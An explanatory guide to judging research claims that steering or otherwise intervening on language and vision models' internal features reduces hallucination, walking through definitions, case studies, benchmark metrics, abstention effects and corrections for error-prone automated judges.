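# How to judge whether intervening on a model's internal features reduces hallucination

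## What a claim of reduced hallucination asserts

Generative AI models produce text, images or transcripts that are usually fluent, but some of this output is false or has no support in the input. Researchers call this hallucination. Some researchers look for patterns of activity inside the model that differ between sound and unsound output. They then change those patterns, or use them to guide further training, and report that the model hallucinates less. For instance, *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method makes Gemma 3, an open model from Google, 58% less likely to hallucinate.

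To judge a number like that, a reader has to know what the researchers counted, what they changed, and why that change should affect the count.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is output that is stated as fact but is false or unsupported by the source, image or audio the model received. A semantic error is output whose meaning departs from what the input shows or asks for. The two overlap, but an output can be one without being the other. For example, a wrong answer to a quiz question is false but contradicts nothing in the input. A drawing with three chairs instead of the four requested departs from the request, but it hardly states a fact.

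The simplest hallucination in text is a wrong fact. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, give the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami as winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. Other cases depend on which source the researcher checks the answer against. Suppose a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher studying summarisation might mark that wrong because it contradicts the passage, while one studying general knowledge might mark it right. Liu and colleagues conclude that an evaluation has to name its reference (a document, a database, the real world) and a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict. Without those choices, they argue, it is unclear what "reduces hallucinations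 by 40%" measures.

Even the standard subcategories of hallucination have changed meaning. "Extrinsic" hallucination used to mean a statement that one could not verify against the source document. In the HalluLens benchmark, it means a response that the model's training data does not support, according to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026).

In image captioning, the reference is the picture. The annotation rules in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) count anything the image does not support as a hallucination, even if it might be true. "This is a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination if the photograph shows a generic tropical beach, but "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background.

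In image generation, the reference is the prompt. If the prompt asks for a red cup to the left of a plate, a blue cup is a semantic error. Qiao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *InfiHall-Bench*, use "hallucination" for any such contradiction or omission of an explicit requirement, including a wrong attribute, a missing object or a wrong layout. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) also includes conflicts with established world knowledge. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) instead reserves the word for what a model adds beyond the prompt. If the image also shows a dog that the prompt didn't mention, the dog counts as a hallucination under that definition but not under Qiao and colleagues' definition. An intervention could therefore lower the hallucination rate under one definition and leave it unchanged under the other.

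In speech transcription, "hallucination" usually means text with no basis in the audio, which is worse than a misheard word. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, found unsupported content in about 1% of transcriptions by Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. In one of their examples, the speaker talks about a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and the transcript adds a "terror knife" and a number of killings. Hallucinations are easy to count in recordings without speech, because the correct transcript is empty and any text is a hallucination. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HalluAudio*, extend the term to models that answer questions about sound, where it covers any claim that the audio does not support.

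### Features, and how researchers find them

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and adds its results to a running total that passes from layer to layer (the "residual stream"). A feature is a measurable pattern in these activations associated with a concept or behaviour. It can be a neuron, a direction or a sparse-autoencoder unit.

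A neuron is a single computing unit, with one activation per token. To find neurons associated with hallucination, researchers label a set of outputs true or false and look for neurons whose activity separates the two. They often fit a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as whether an answer is false from the activations, and pick the neurons it weights most heavily. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how one neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. Switching off such a neuron disturbs all of them.

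A direction is a fixed mixture of many activations, which one can picture as an arrow in the space of all possible activations. Researchers usually find one by subtraction. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) average Whisper's activations separately over clips that do and do not trigger hallucinations, then take the difference.

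A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active units out of many, in the hope that each unit stands for one concept. Aparin and colleagues use one, trained without labels, that turns 768 activations into 6,144 units, with 50 active at a time. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of probes without known labels. This is a useful description because the researcher has thousands of detectors and must work out which, if any, detects hallucination. Each unit also has its own direction, which it contributes when the SAE converts the units back into activations.

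Barez and colleagues warn that many features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may be non-causal or illusory, and that even a well-confirmed internal mechanism does not necessarily give reliable control over the behaviour.

### Ways of intervening

A feature intervention changes a model's behaviour by amplifying, suppressing or adding a feature, or by using the feature's readout to guide training or output. The most direct method, called steering, is to add a vector to the model's activations. The researcher replaces the activation x at some layer with x + αd while the model runs, where d is the direction and α sets the strength. The 2023 method Inference-Time Intervention works this way. Steering can also subtract a component, as in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, where Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) remove the part of the activation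 that lies along a few directions linked to hallucination.

To intervene on a neuron, the researcher multiplies its activation by a chosen number. Zero switches the neuron off, and two doubles its activation. Experiments on H-Neurons, whose activity correlates with hallucination, use this method. To intervene on SAE units, the researcher converts the model's activations into units, scales the chosen ones, and converts the result back. Aparin and colleagues damped the units that their classifier associates with hallucination and boosted those it associates with the absence of hallucination. The small Whisper model's hallucination rate on non-speech audio then fell from 72.63% to 14.11%.

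Prasad and colleagues use probes to supply the reward in training, without changing the model's activations directly. One pair of probes finds factual claims in the model's text and flags those likely to be false. The model then has to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim, and two further probes score its retractions and corrections. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The reported 58% reduction is for the whole system, including the probes. Of those 58 points, 10 come from the trained model making fewer false claims, 13 from retractions and corrections that resolve the claim, and 35 from placing those corrections in the text while the model is still writing it. Without the probes, the trained model should show a reduction much closer to 10% than 58%.

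### One study from start to finish

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a language model can recall facts about a named person or thing. Their study includes the steps found in most work of this kind.

They first took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and prompted Gemma 2 (an earlier Google model) to complete facts about each one. They labeled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got every one wrong, and discarded the cases in between. They put half of the entities in a training set, a tenth in a validation set and the rest in a test set.

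They then computed how often each SAE unit in every layer was active on the last token of known names and how often on unknown ones. The difference is the unit's separation score. A unit active on 80% of unknown players and 10% of known players would score 0.7 for players. Since they wanted a general feature, they ranked each unit by its worst score across the four types of entity, so a unit that scored 0.7 for players but 0.1 for songs would be ranked no higher than 0.1. They also excluded units that were active on more than 2% of random text. They selected the top-ranked "known entity" feature and the top-ranked "unknown entity" feature, and choosing a unit also determined the layer.

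They then used the validation set to choose the steering strength. An example from their appendix shows why the strength matters. Without steering, the model gives Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, one of the unknown players. At a strength of 200, it replies that it has no access to such information. At 500, it describes Barnhorst, who comes from a list of basketball players, as a professional soccer player, and by 1,100 its sentences are incoherent. Ferrando and colleagues chose strengths between 400 and 550, a range that includes the strength at which the model called Barnhorst a soccer player.

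They put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of the model. They ran the model without the intervention (the baseline), with it (the steered model), and with a control intervention using ten random SAE units at the same layer and strength. The judge, meaning the rule or model that labels each output, was a list of stock refusal phrases. Amplifying the unknown-entity feature in the smaller Gemma 2 model raised refusals to almost 100% for all four types of entity. Amplifying the known-entity feature lowered refusals slightly. In one case, the baseline declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but the steered model gave August 1, 1994.

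This experiment measures abstention, a reply that declines to answer or says the model does not know. Ferrando and colleagues claim an effect on refusal and do not present the method as a cure for hallucination. A model that refuses every question about obscure players will state fewer falsehoods about them, but the steering in this experiment also made the model refuse to say where LeBron James was born.

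### Four statistical terms

Every figure of this kind comes from a sample. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested the large Whisper model on 800 clips of environmental sound, and the unmodified model produced text for 44.25% of them. Another 800 similar clips would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error is the typical size of this variation, here about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the result, which gives a range of about 41% to 48%. If the test were repeated on many samples, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true rate. With only 100 clips, the interval would run from about 35% to 54%.

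A null hypothesis is the explanation that a test is designed to rule out, usually that the intervention makes no difference. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. A p-value of 0.03 means that if the intervention did nothing, about 3 in 100 such experiments would show a gap at least this large. The p-value is not the probability that the intervention does nothing. By convention, researchers often call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

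In a secondary experiment, Ferrando and colleagues studied attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Their null hypothesis was that steering with an entity feature changes attention to the entity's name no more than steering with a random SAE unit. They compared each feature with ten random units. The known-entity feature had a significantly larger effect in all ten comparisons for both Gemma 2 models and in seven of ten for Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown-entity feature had a significantly larger effect in nine comparisons for the smaller Gemma, one for the larger and all ten for Llama.

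### The argument in seven premises

The claim that intervening on a feature makes a model hallucinate less rests on several premises, each of which can fail separately. If the chosen feature is not responsible for the reduction, the explanation is wrong, but the reduction may still be real and even useful. It is worse if the measure does not count hallucinations, because then all the other evidence is about some other quantity.

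1. The measure counts hallucinations. A tally of refusal phrases does not, and a judge that mislabels outputs may not either.

2. The reduction is large enough to matter. Halving a rate can mean going from 60% to 30% or from 2% to 1%. It also has a price: in its strongest setting, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's method rejected 9.69% of the genuine speech clips in their validation data.

3. The reduction is not chance. A different 100 questions, drawn the same way, should not be likely to erase it.

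4. It recurs across runs. Text sampling, data splitting and training all involve random choices, which a number called the seed fixes. Barez and colleagues list instability across seeds among the failure modes of SAEs, so a second SAE trained on the same model may lack the feature that the first one offered.

5. The chosen feature is responsible. A hard enough push in any direction can change what a model outputs, and a control intervention shows how much of the effect a random push would have produced.

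6. The result is not a product of searching. Among thousands of units, some will look good by luck. When the top unknown-entity feature for the larger Gemma model passed only one attention test in ten, Ferrando and colleagues pointed out that the second-ranked feature passed nine. That may well be a real effect, but a runner-up that gets attention because the winner failed needs a fresh test.

7. It holds on other data. This requires at least a held-out set, data used neither to find the feature nor to set the layer or strength, and preferably an adversarial set, whose items someone chose or built to make the model or the intervention fail. Ferrando and colleagues checked their features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity feature was active on 53% to 76% of the titles, depending on the model, and the known-entity feature on 6% to 22%. So the features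 still detect something on new material. Whether steering with them still works is a separate matter, and in Llama 3.1 8B, amplifying the known-entity feature did not lower refusals as it had in Gemma.

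## Counting hallucinations and checking the judge

A hallucination rate is the number of outputs or claims that the judge flags, divided by the number of questions, attempted answers, responses or claims. An intervention can lower the rate with one of these denominators while barely changing it with another.

### Questions, attempts, responses and claims

For questions with short answers, errors per question means the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions. Errors per attempted answer leaves the abstentions out of the denominator. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, first as it is and then with some feature amplified:

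| | Baseline | With the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 40 |
| Wrong | 40 | 25 |
| Abstained | 10 | 35 |
| Errors per question | 40% | 25% |
| Errors per attempted answer | 44% | 38% |

Errors per question fall by more than a third, but errors per attempted answer fall by about an eighth, and the model loses ten correct answers. Reporting only the first figure makes the intervention look far better than reporting only the second.

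Abstaining at random doesn't reduce a model's errors per attempt. If the baseline withheld 25 of its 90 answers at random, it would lose about 14 correct answers and 11 wrong ones, and 44% of the rest would still be wrong. In the example, 15 of the 25 withheld answers are wrong, assuming the model's other answers stay the same. The intervention therefore picks out wrong answers only slightly better than chance.

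Longer outputs contain many claims, so hallucination can also be measured as the average number of false claims per response or as the share of all claims that are false. If an intervention shortens the average biography from 20 claims to 10, and the false ones go from 4 to 2, false claims per response halve. But the share of claims that are false stays at 20%, and the reader gets 8 true claims instead of 16. The same distinction applies to Prasad and colleagues' 58%, which is a reduction in claims.

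### How benchmarks score an abstention

Factuality benchmarks differ in how they score abstentions. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its summary score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. In the example above, that score falls from 53% to 48%.

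AA-Omniscience, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis released in 2025, adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention. The example's score rises from 10 to 15. The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. This rate falls from 80% (40 of 50) to 42% (25 of 60). The same intervention therefore counts as a step backwards, a small improvement or a near-halving of hallucination, depending on the formula.

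The formulas differ in how heavily they penalize a wrong answer. If one wrong answer cancels out w correct ones, the baseline scores 50 − 40w and the steered model scores 40 − 25w. The scores are equal when w is two thirds, and the steered model scores higher when w is above that. Someone checking drug doses would set w far above two thirds, while someone brainstorming for a pub quiz might set it near zero.

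A researcher can avoid choosing w by comparing the two versions at equal coverage, the share of questions that the model attempts. The intervention cut coverage from 90% to 65%, so the baseline should also be limited to 65 answers. To do this, the researcher ranks the baseline's 90 answers by confidence, for instance by the probability that the model gave to each, and withholds the 25 least confident. If the baseline then gets 22 of its 65 answers wrong, against 25 for the steered model, withholding low-confidence answers works better than steering, and the feature is a worse guide to when to abstain than the model's own probabilities. If the baseline gets 30 wrong, the feature adds something beyond those probabilities. The researcher should fix the confidence cut-off on other questions and repeat the comparison at several levels of coverage, since a single level could make either version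 look better than it is.

It also helps to compare the two versions only on the questions both attempted. If the steered model gives the same 65 answers as before, both versions make the same 25 errors, so the intervention has changed which questions the model answers but not the answers it gives. At the strengths Ferrando and colleagues used on unknown entities, refusal rates were so close to 100% that errors per attempt would be based on only a handful of answers.

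### Captions that name absent objects

Vision-language models take an image and a text prompt and reply in text. The usual test of their captions is CHAIR, a metric from 2018. It checks each mention of the 80 object types labelled in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, against the labels for that picture. CHAIR_S is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. CHAIR_I is the share of all object mentions that refer to absent objects.

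CHAIR_S depends heavily on caption length. If each object a model names has a 5% chance of being absent, a caption naming 5 objects has a 23% chance of at least one hallucination, and a caption naming 10 has a 40% chance. CHAIR_I depends on length less directly, but models tend to hallucinate more towards the end of a long caption, so cutting captions short can lower it too. Neither metric measures what a caption leaves out, so a caption that reads "a photograph" gets a perfect CHAIR_S. A study therefore needs to report both caption length and recall, the share of objects in the picture that the caption mentions.

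Park, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *SAVE*, steered three open vision-language models with one SAE unit each. To find each unit, they asked 10,000 questions about whether an object was in an image, and in half of them it was. Like Ferrando and colleagues, they chose the unit with the highest separation score, but they compared correct with incorrect answers. Amplifying this unit lowered CHAIR_S from 31.2% to 21.4% in LLaVA-1.6, from 34.2% to 28.0% in LLaVA-NeXT and from 40.0% to 20.2% in Qwen2-VL. Amplifying a random unit instead left LLaVA-1.6 at 31.0%, averaged over five such units.

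Steering shortened LLaVA-NeXT's output from 215 tokens to 174, according to an efficiency comparison in the supplement to the conference version, *SAVE* (2026). A rival method called Devils generated only 60 tokens and had the lowest CHAIR_S on that model, 21.4%. Of the five mitigation methods in that comparison, the two with the shortest output had the two lowest CHAIR_S figures. The supplement also reports that when the steering is too strong, the model repeats blanks or asks the user for more information about the image. Such replies contain no hallucinated objects. Park and colleagues rightly left those settings out of their results, but CHAIR scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

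They give no caption lengths for Qwen2-VL, the model with the largest improvement, but the two CHAIR figures allow a rough estimate. CHAIR_S halved, while CHAIR_I fell only from 7.2% to 5.9%. If hallucinated objects are scattered at random over the captions, a CHAIR_S of 40.0% corresponds to about 0.51 of them per caption (−ln(1 − 0.400)). Since 7.2% of the named objects were hallucinated, each caption named about 7 objects in total. The same calculation after steering gives 0.23 hallucinated objects out of about 4, so the steered model was probably naming far fewer objects. If it had still named 7, the lower CHAIR_I would have brought CHAIR_S down to about 34%, not 20%. Random scatter is a crude assumption, and the hallucinations may instead have bunched together in fewer captions. For the two LLaVA models, the estimated number of objects hardly changes, so their improvement is more convincing.

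Hua, He and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation*, used two SAE directions, one active on objects in the picture and the other on hallucinated objects. They added the first to the model's activations on image tokens and subtracted the second from its activations on the text it was generating. Unlike Park and colleagues, they print the average caption length beside their main CHAIR results. Shorter captions can't explain the drops in CHAIR_S. It fell from 29.6% to 25.2% in LLaVA-NeXT while the length went from 166 to 163, and from 49.4% to 41.1% in LLaVA-1.5 while the length stayed at about 82 or 83. In InstructBLIP it fell from 45.4% to 38.5% even though the captions grew from 92 to 103.

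The appendix by Hua and colleagues shows how misleading CHAIR_S can be at higher strengths. In LLaVA-NeXT, the strongest setting lowered CHAIR_S to 2.6%, but descriptions shrank to a third of their former length. In InstructBLIP, the strongest setting gave a CHAIR_S of 0.8% with descriptions almost four times as long as normal, but CHAIR_I was 22%. A CHAIR_S of 0.8% means that about 4 captions out of 500 contained a hallucinated object. If each of those contained just one, a CHAIR_I of 22% implies that all 500 captions together named fewer than 20 objects. CHAIR_S and length alone would not have revealed this problem. Hua and colleagues recognised the strongest settings as failures and chose milder ones.

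Even at the milder settings, some grades for answer quality fell. GPT-4o graded answers to 60 questions about varied images, on a scale of 1 to 10. LLaVA-NeXT's grade for detail fell from 6.0 to 5.3. LLaVA-1.5's grade for accuracy fell from 5.3 to 4.7, although its CHAIR_S had improved by 8 points.

In *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*, Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) intervened earlier, in the part of the model that encodes the image. Their "neurons" are SAE units. They ran the encoder on the image and on a noisy copy, then amplified the units that responded more to the clean version, except for ten that are among the most active for every image. With captions capped at 128 tokens, CHAIR_S in LLaVA-1.5 fell from 55.1% to 51.2%, a smaller improvement than in the other two studies. They also tested on AMBER, which measures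 how many of the annotated objects a description covers. Coverage rose from 51.0% to 52.4%, while the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 34.7%. This is modest evidence that the intervention reduced hallucination without making the model mention fewer of the objects present.

### Yes-or-no questions about images

POPE, from 2023, uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" instead of captions. According to *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026), it has three sets of 3,000 questions each, and the right answer is "yes" for exactly half. The absent objects were picked at random in one set, from the most common objects in another, and from objects that usually appear alongside what is in the picture in the third, adversarial set. The official measures include precision, recall, their harmonic mean F1, and the share of "yes" answers. Researchers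 differ in how they extract an answer, for instance by searching the generated text for "yes" or by comparing the probabilities of particular tokens, so a study has to use the same method for the baseline and the steered model.

A hallucination on POPE is a "yes" about an absent object, so the easiest way to reduce hallucinations is to say "no" more often. Suppose a model says "yes" to 90% of the present objects and 30% of the absent ones. Its accuracy is 80%, and 60% of its answers are "yes". Suppose it then becomes slightly more reluctant to say "yes", and does so for 82% of the present objects and 18% of the absent ones. Accuracy rises to 82% and hallucinations fall by 40%, although the model is no better at telling present objects from absent ones and only requires stronger evidence to say "yes".

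A method can also shift the model's answers towards "yes". Contrastive decoding methods compare the model's predictions with those it makes from a degraded input, such as a noisy image. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) reports results for one of them, VCD, on two question sets. VCD made the model say "yes" more often on both, but this improved accuracy only on the set where the model had said it too rarely. On random questions about COCO images, the share of "yes" answers rose from 39.2% to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions about another image collection, the share of "yes" answers rose from 54.0% to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

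*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) includes a control that replaces the whole method with a single constant, added to the model's score on every question regardless of the image. The best constant gave 86.86% accuracy on POPE, against 85.49% for the unmodified model, and beat all three contrastive methods in the study. Any feature study could copy this control, and a feature intervention that can't beat a constant has not improved the model's vision.

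None of the three SAE studies reports the share of "yes" answers. Where a study gives both accuracy and F1, however, a reader can work it out, because exactly half of the correct answers are "yes":

share of "yes" = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − F1) − ½

The share of absent objects that the model affirms is then the share of "yes", minus accuracy, plus ½.

For Qwen2-VL on the adversarial set, Park and colleagues report an accuracy of 86.70% and an F1 of 86.43% before steering, and 85.17% and 85.90% after. These figures imply that the share of "yes" answers rose from about 48% to 55%, and that the model said "yes" to about 20% of the absent objects, up from 11%. On the popular set, accuracy rose slightly, from 88.63% to 88.93%, because the model recognised more of the objects that were present, but it also said "yes" to about 13% of the absent objects, up from 7%. Qwen2-VL therefore hallucinated more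 when asked directly about objects, even though it had the largest fall in CHAIR_S. LLaVA-1.6's false "yes" rate on the adversarial set fell from about 17% to 15%.

Park and colleagues tested for this kind of bias in LLaVA-NeXT by counting the answers that steering had corrected. They found 37 changes from "yes" to "no" and 41 from "no" to "yes", and concluded that steering favours neither answer. But this count leaves out the answers that steering made wrong, and they did not repeat it for Qwen2-VL.

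The same arithmetic works on Lyu and colleagues' results. On the adversarial set, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 75.87% to 79.16%. Most of the gain came from recognising more of the objects that were present (about 92%, up from 87%), which is not a reduction in hallucination. The false "yes" rate fell only from about 35% to 34%. Hua and colleagues report only an F1 score averaged over the three sets, so their false "yes" rate can't be calculated. The F1 score rose by about half a point in the two LLaVA models and fell slightly in InstructBLIP.

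| Study | CHAIR_S before and after | Caption length | Recall in captions | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 31.2→21.4, 34.2→28.0, 40.0→20.2 | One model of three | No | No, but derivable |
| Hua and colleagues | 29.6→25.2, 49.4→41.1, 45.4→38.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Lyu and colleagues | 55.1→51.2 (LLaVA-1.5) | Only a cap of 128 tokens | Yes, on AMBER | No, but derivable |

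*Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025), which is not a feature study, adds one column beside accuracy and F1 for the gap between the share of questions the model answers "yes" and the share whose correct answer is "yes".

### Images made from prompts

For text-to-image models, evaluators usually split the prompt into separate requirements and check the image against each one. TIFA, a 2023 method, turns the requirements into questions and has a vision-language model answer them from the image. GenEval, from the same year, uses an object detector to check counts, colours and positions. The error rate again depends on the denominator. If the prompt asks for a red cup to the left of a plate and the cup is blue, the error rate is 25% when counted by requirement (cup, plate, colour and position) and 100% when counted by image. Checking only the listed requirements also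 misses anything the image adds to the prompt. The checker is also a model, and it can detect objects that aren't there.

### Correcting for a judge that makes mistakes

For free-form answers, the judge is usually a language model. Park and colleagues' results on MMHal-Bench, for instance, depend on GPT-4's judgments of 96 answers. By those judgments, LLaVA-NeXT's hallucination rate fell from 45% to 29%.

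Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real hallucinations that it flags. Specificity is the share of sound outputs that it leaves alone. Let h be the true hallucination rate. The judge's flags come partly from hallucinations it catches and partly from sound outputs it flags by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × h + (1 − specificity) × (1 − h)

Collecting the terms that contain h gives

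observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × h + (1 − specificity)

and solving for h gives the corrected rate:

h = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 0.8 × 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 38% of outputs when the true hallucination rate is 40%, and 31% when the true rate is 30%. A real improvement of 10 points is therefore measured as 7. The shrinkage factor is sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.7, which statisticians call Youden's J. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that flags outputs at random has a J of 0. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both versions of the model,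 dividing the measured improvement by J estimates the real one.

The correction makes the estimated rate less precise, because the researcher has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels. Suppose the judge in this example flags 38% of 1,000 outputs, and humans have labelled 100 hallucinations and 100 sound outputs to measure its accuracy. The raw 38% has a margin of error of about 3 points either side. The corrected 40% has a margin of about 8 points, by the formula in Lee and colleagues. A study that reports the corrected rate with the original margin overstates its precision.

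*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether comments from two reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar, over 65,704 pairs of comments. On 164 pairs that humans had also labelled, the model found 61 of the 70 similar pairs and rejected 91 of the 94 others, for a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.97. To get a confidence interval, the study drew new samples of papers and new values of sensitivity and specificity 10,000 times, and corrected the rate each time. It lists as a limitation its assumption that the judge's error rates are the same across all the pairs.

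### When the intervention changes the judge's accuracy

That assumption is risky for feature interventions, because they often change how the model writes. Suppose the steered model becomes vaguer. Instead of a wrong year, it now gives "in the early twentieth century", which is still wrong but harder to catch. The true hallucination rate stays at 40%, but the judge's sensitivity drops from 0.8 to 0.6. The judge now flags 0.6 × 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 30% of the outputs, down from 38%. That 8-point drop is larger than the 7-point drop the judge would show for a real 10-point improvement if its sensitivity had stayed at 0.8.

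Applying the correction with the old sensitivity increases the error. It turns the observed 30% into (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.7, or about 29%, so the study would report a fall from 40% to 29% and present it as corrected for bias.

CHAIR has the same weakness, even though it doesn't use a language model. It only checks words for its 80 object types, so a model that stops writing "fork" and starts writing "utensils" gets a better result. Language-model judges are also likely to react to style. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses features such as response length and formatting to model how each judge differs from human preferences.

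Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how serious this problem can be with real judges. The paper compares the accuracy of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was ahead by 4.8 points, but the judge Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the correction with one set of error rates for both models moved the estimate to 33.0 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero by a wide margin. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the corrected estimate was 21.8 points behind. These errors arose because both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's, which is barely better than guessing.

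Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Dividing by a J of 0.09 greatly magnifies small errors in the estimate.

A baseline model and its steered copy have more in common than Gemma and Qwen do, so the judge may well be similarly accurate on both versions. The researcher still has to check this, and small effects can be misleading even when the check finds no clear difference. On Fiedler's mathematics questions, Gemma and Qwen were only 0.3 points apart, and the data did not clearly show that the judges treated them differently. Yet both judges put Gemma significantly behind, by about 4 points. If an intervention study reports a 4-point reduction from raw judge labels, judge error could likewise account for it.

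Fiedler recommends that studies report sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, along with the difference in J and its confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong sign that the same correction won't work for both models. An interval that includes zero is necessary for using one correction but not sufficient, since too few human labels can also produce such an interval.

### Combining human labels with the judge's

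Prediction-powered inference gets around the need for error rates altogether. The judge labels a large set of outputs, and humans label a small random sample that the judge labels too. The researcher takes the judge's rate on the large set and subtracts the judge's average error on the small one:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the large set − average of (judge's label − human label) on the small set

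In the earlier example, the vague model's true hallucination rate is 40%, but the judge flags only 30% of 2,000 outputs. On another 200 outputs, the judge flags 60 and humans find 80 hallucinations, so the judge's rate is 10 points too low. Adding those 10 points gives a corrected rate of 40%, which removes the false improvement.

This only works if the 200 labelled outputs come from the steered model. Human labels from the baseline won't work even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, because the judge's average error also depends on the true rate. With the original judge, the average error was −2 points when the true rate was 40% (38% observed) and +1 point when it was 30% (31% observed), so applying the baseline's correction to the steered model would give 33% instead of 30%. Lee and colleagues prefer the sensitivity-and-specificity formula because it stays valid when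 the true rate changes, as long as the judge's error rates don't. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than this formula in large samples when the labelled outputs are a random sample of the ones under study. If an intervention may change the model's style, it is safer to label new outputs from both versions and apply prediction-powered inference, which makes better use of those labels.

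With the mediocre judge above, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 3.4 points, barely better than the 3.5 from using the 200 human labels alone. A variant called PPI++ reduces this to about 3.0 by multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight chosen to minimise the error. If the judge had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, even the unweighted version would reach 2.2 points, about as good as 500 human labels alone. As the judge gets worse, PPI++ gives it less weight and relies more on the human labels. PPI++ was also the best of the methods in Fiedler's biology test, where it correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated the lead at 14 or 15 points.

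For many studies, it is sensible to count only the human labels. Lee and colleagues worked out when a judge corrected with the sensitivity-and-specificity formula is better than human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two replies is better, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

All of these methods treat the human labels as the truth, so the labels need to be reliable. In a blind audit, annotators see outputs from the baseline and the steered model in random order, without being told which model produced each one or what the judge decided. Otherwise they may go easier on the version they hope will win, or agree with the judge. At least two people should label some of the same outputs, so that readers can see how often humans disagree. Hua and colleagues took similar precautions with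 their automatic judge, randomly swapping the order of the two answers and having GPT-4o grade each pair four times. The labeled outputs should also be a random sample, not just the suspicious cases, because most of these methods assume that the choice of what to label does not depend on earlier results, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

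An audit also has to be large enough to detect a change in the judge's sensitivity. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 0.8 to 0.6 requires about 80 real hallucinations from each version of the model. That means labelling about 200 outputs from each version if the hallucination rate is 40%, or about 1,600 if it is 5%.

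## How large the reduction is

Once a researcher has reliable labels for both versions of a model, they can easily calculate the size of the change. But they can express it in several ways, and the same result can look large in one and small in another.

### Four ways to express the same change

The absolute risk difference is the baseline hallucination rate minus the rate with the intervention, in percentage points. The relative reduction is that difference divided by the baseline rate. The odds ratio is the odds of a hallucination with the intervention divided by the odds without it, where the odds are the number of hallucinated answers divided by the number of sound ones. The number of answers per hallucination avoided is 1 divided by the absolute risk difference. Medical researchers call the equivalent figure for patients the number needed to treat.

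| | From 40% to 30% | From 4% to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk difference | 10 points | 1 point |
| Relative reduction | 25% | 25% |
| Odds ratio | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Answers per hallucination avoided | 10 | 100 |

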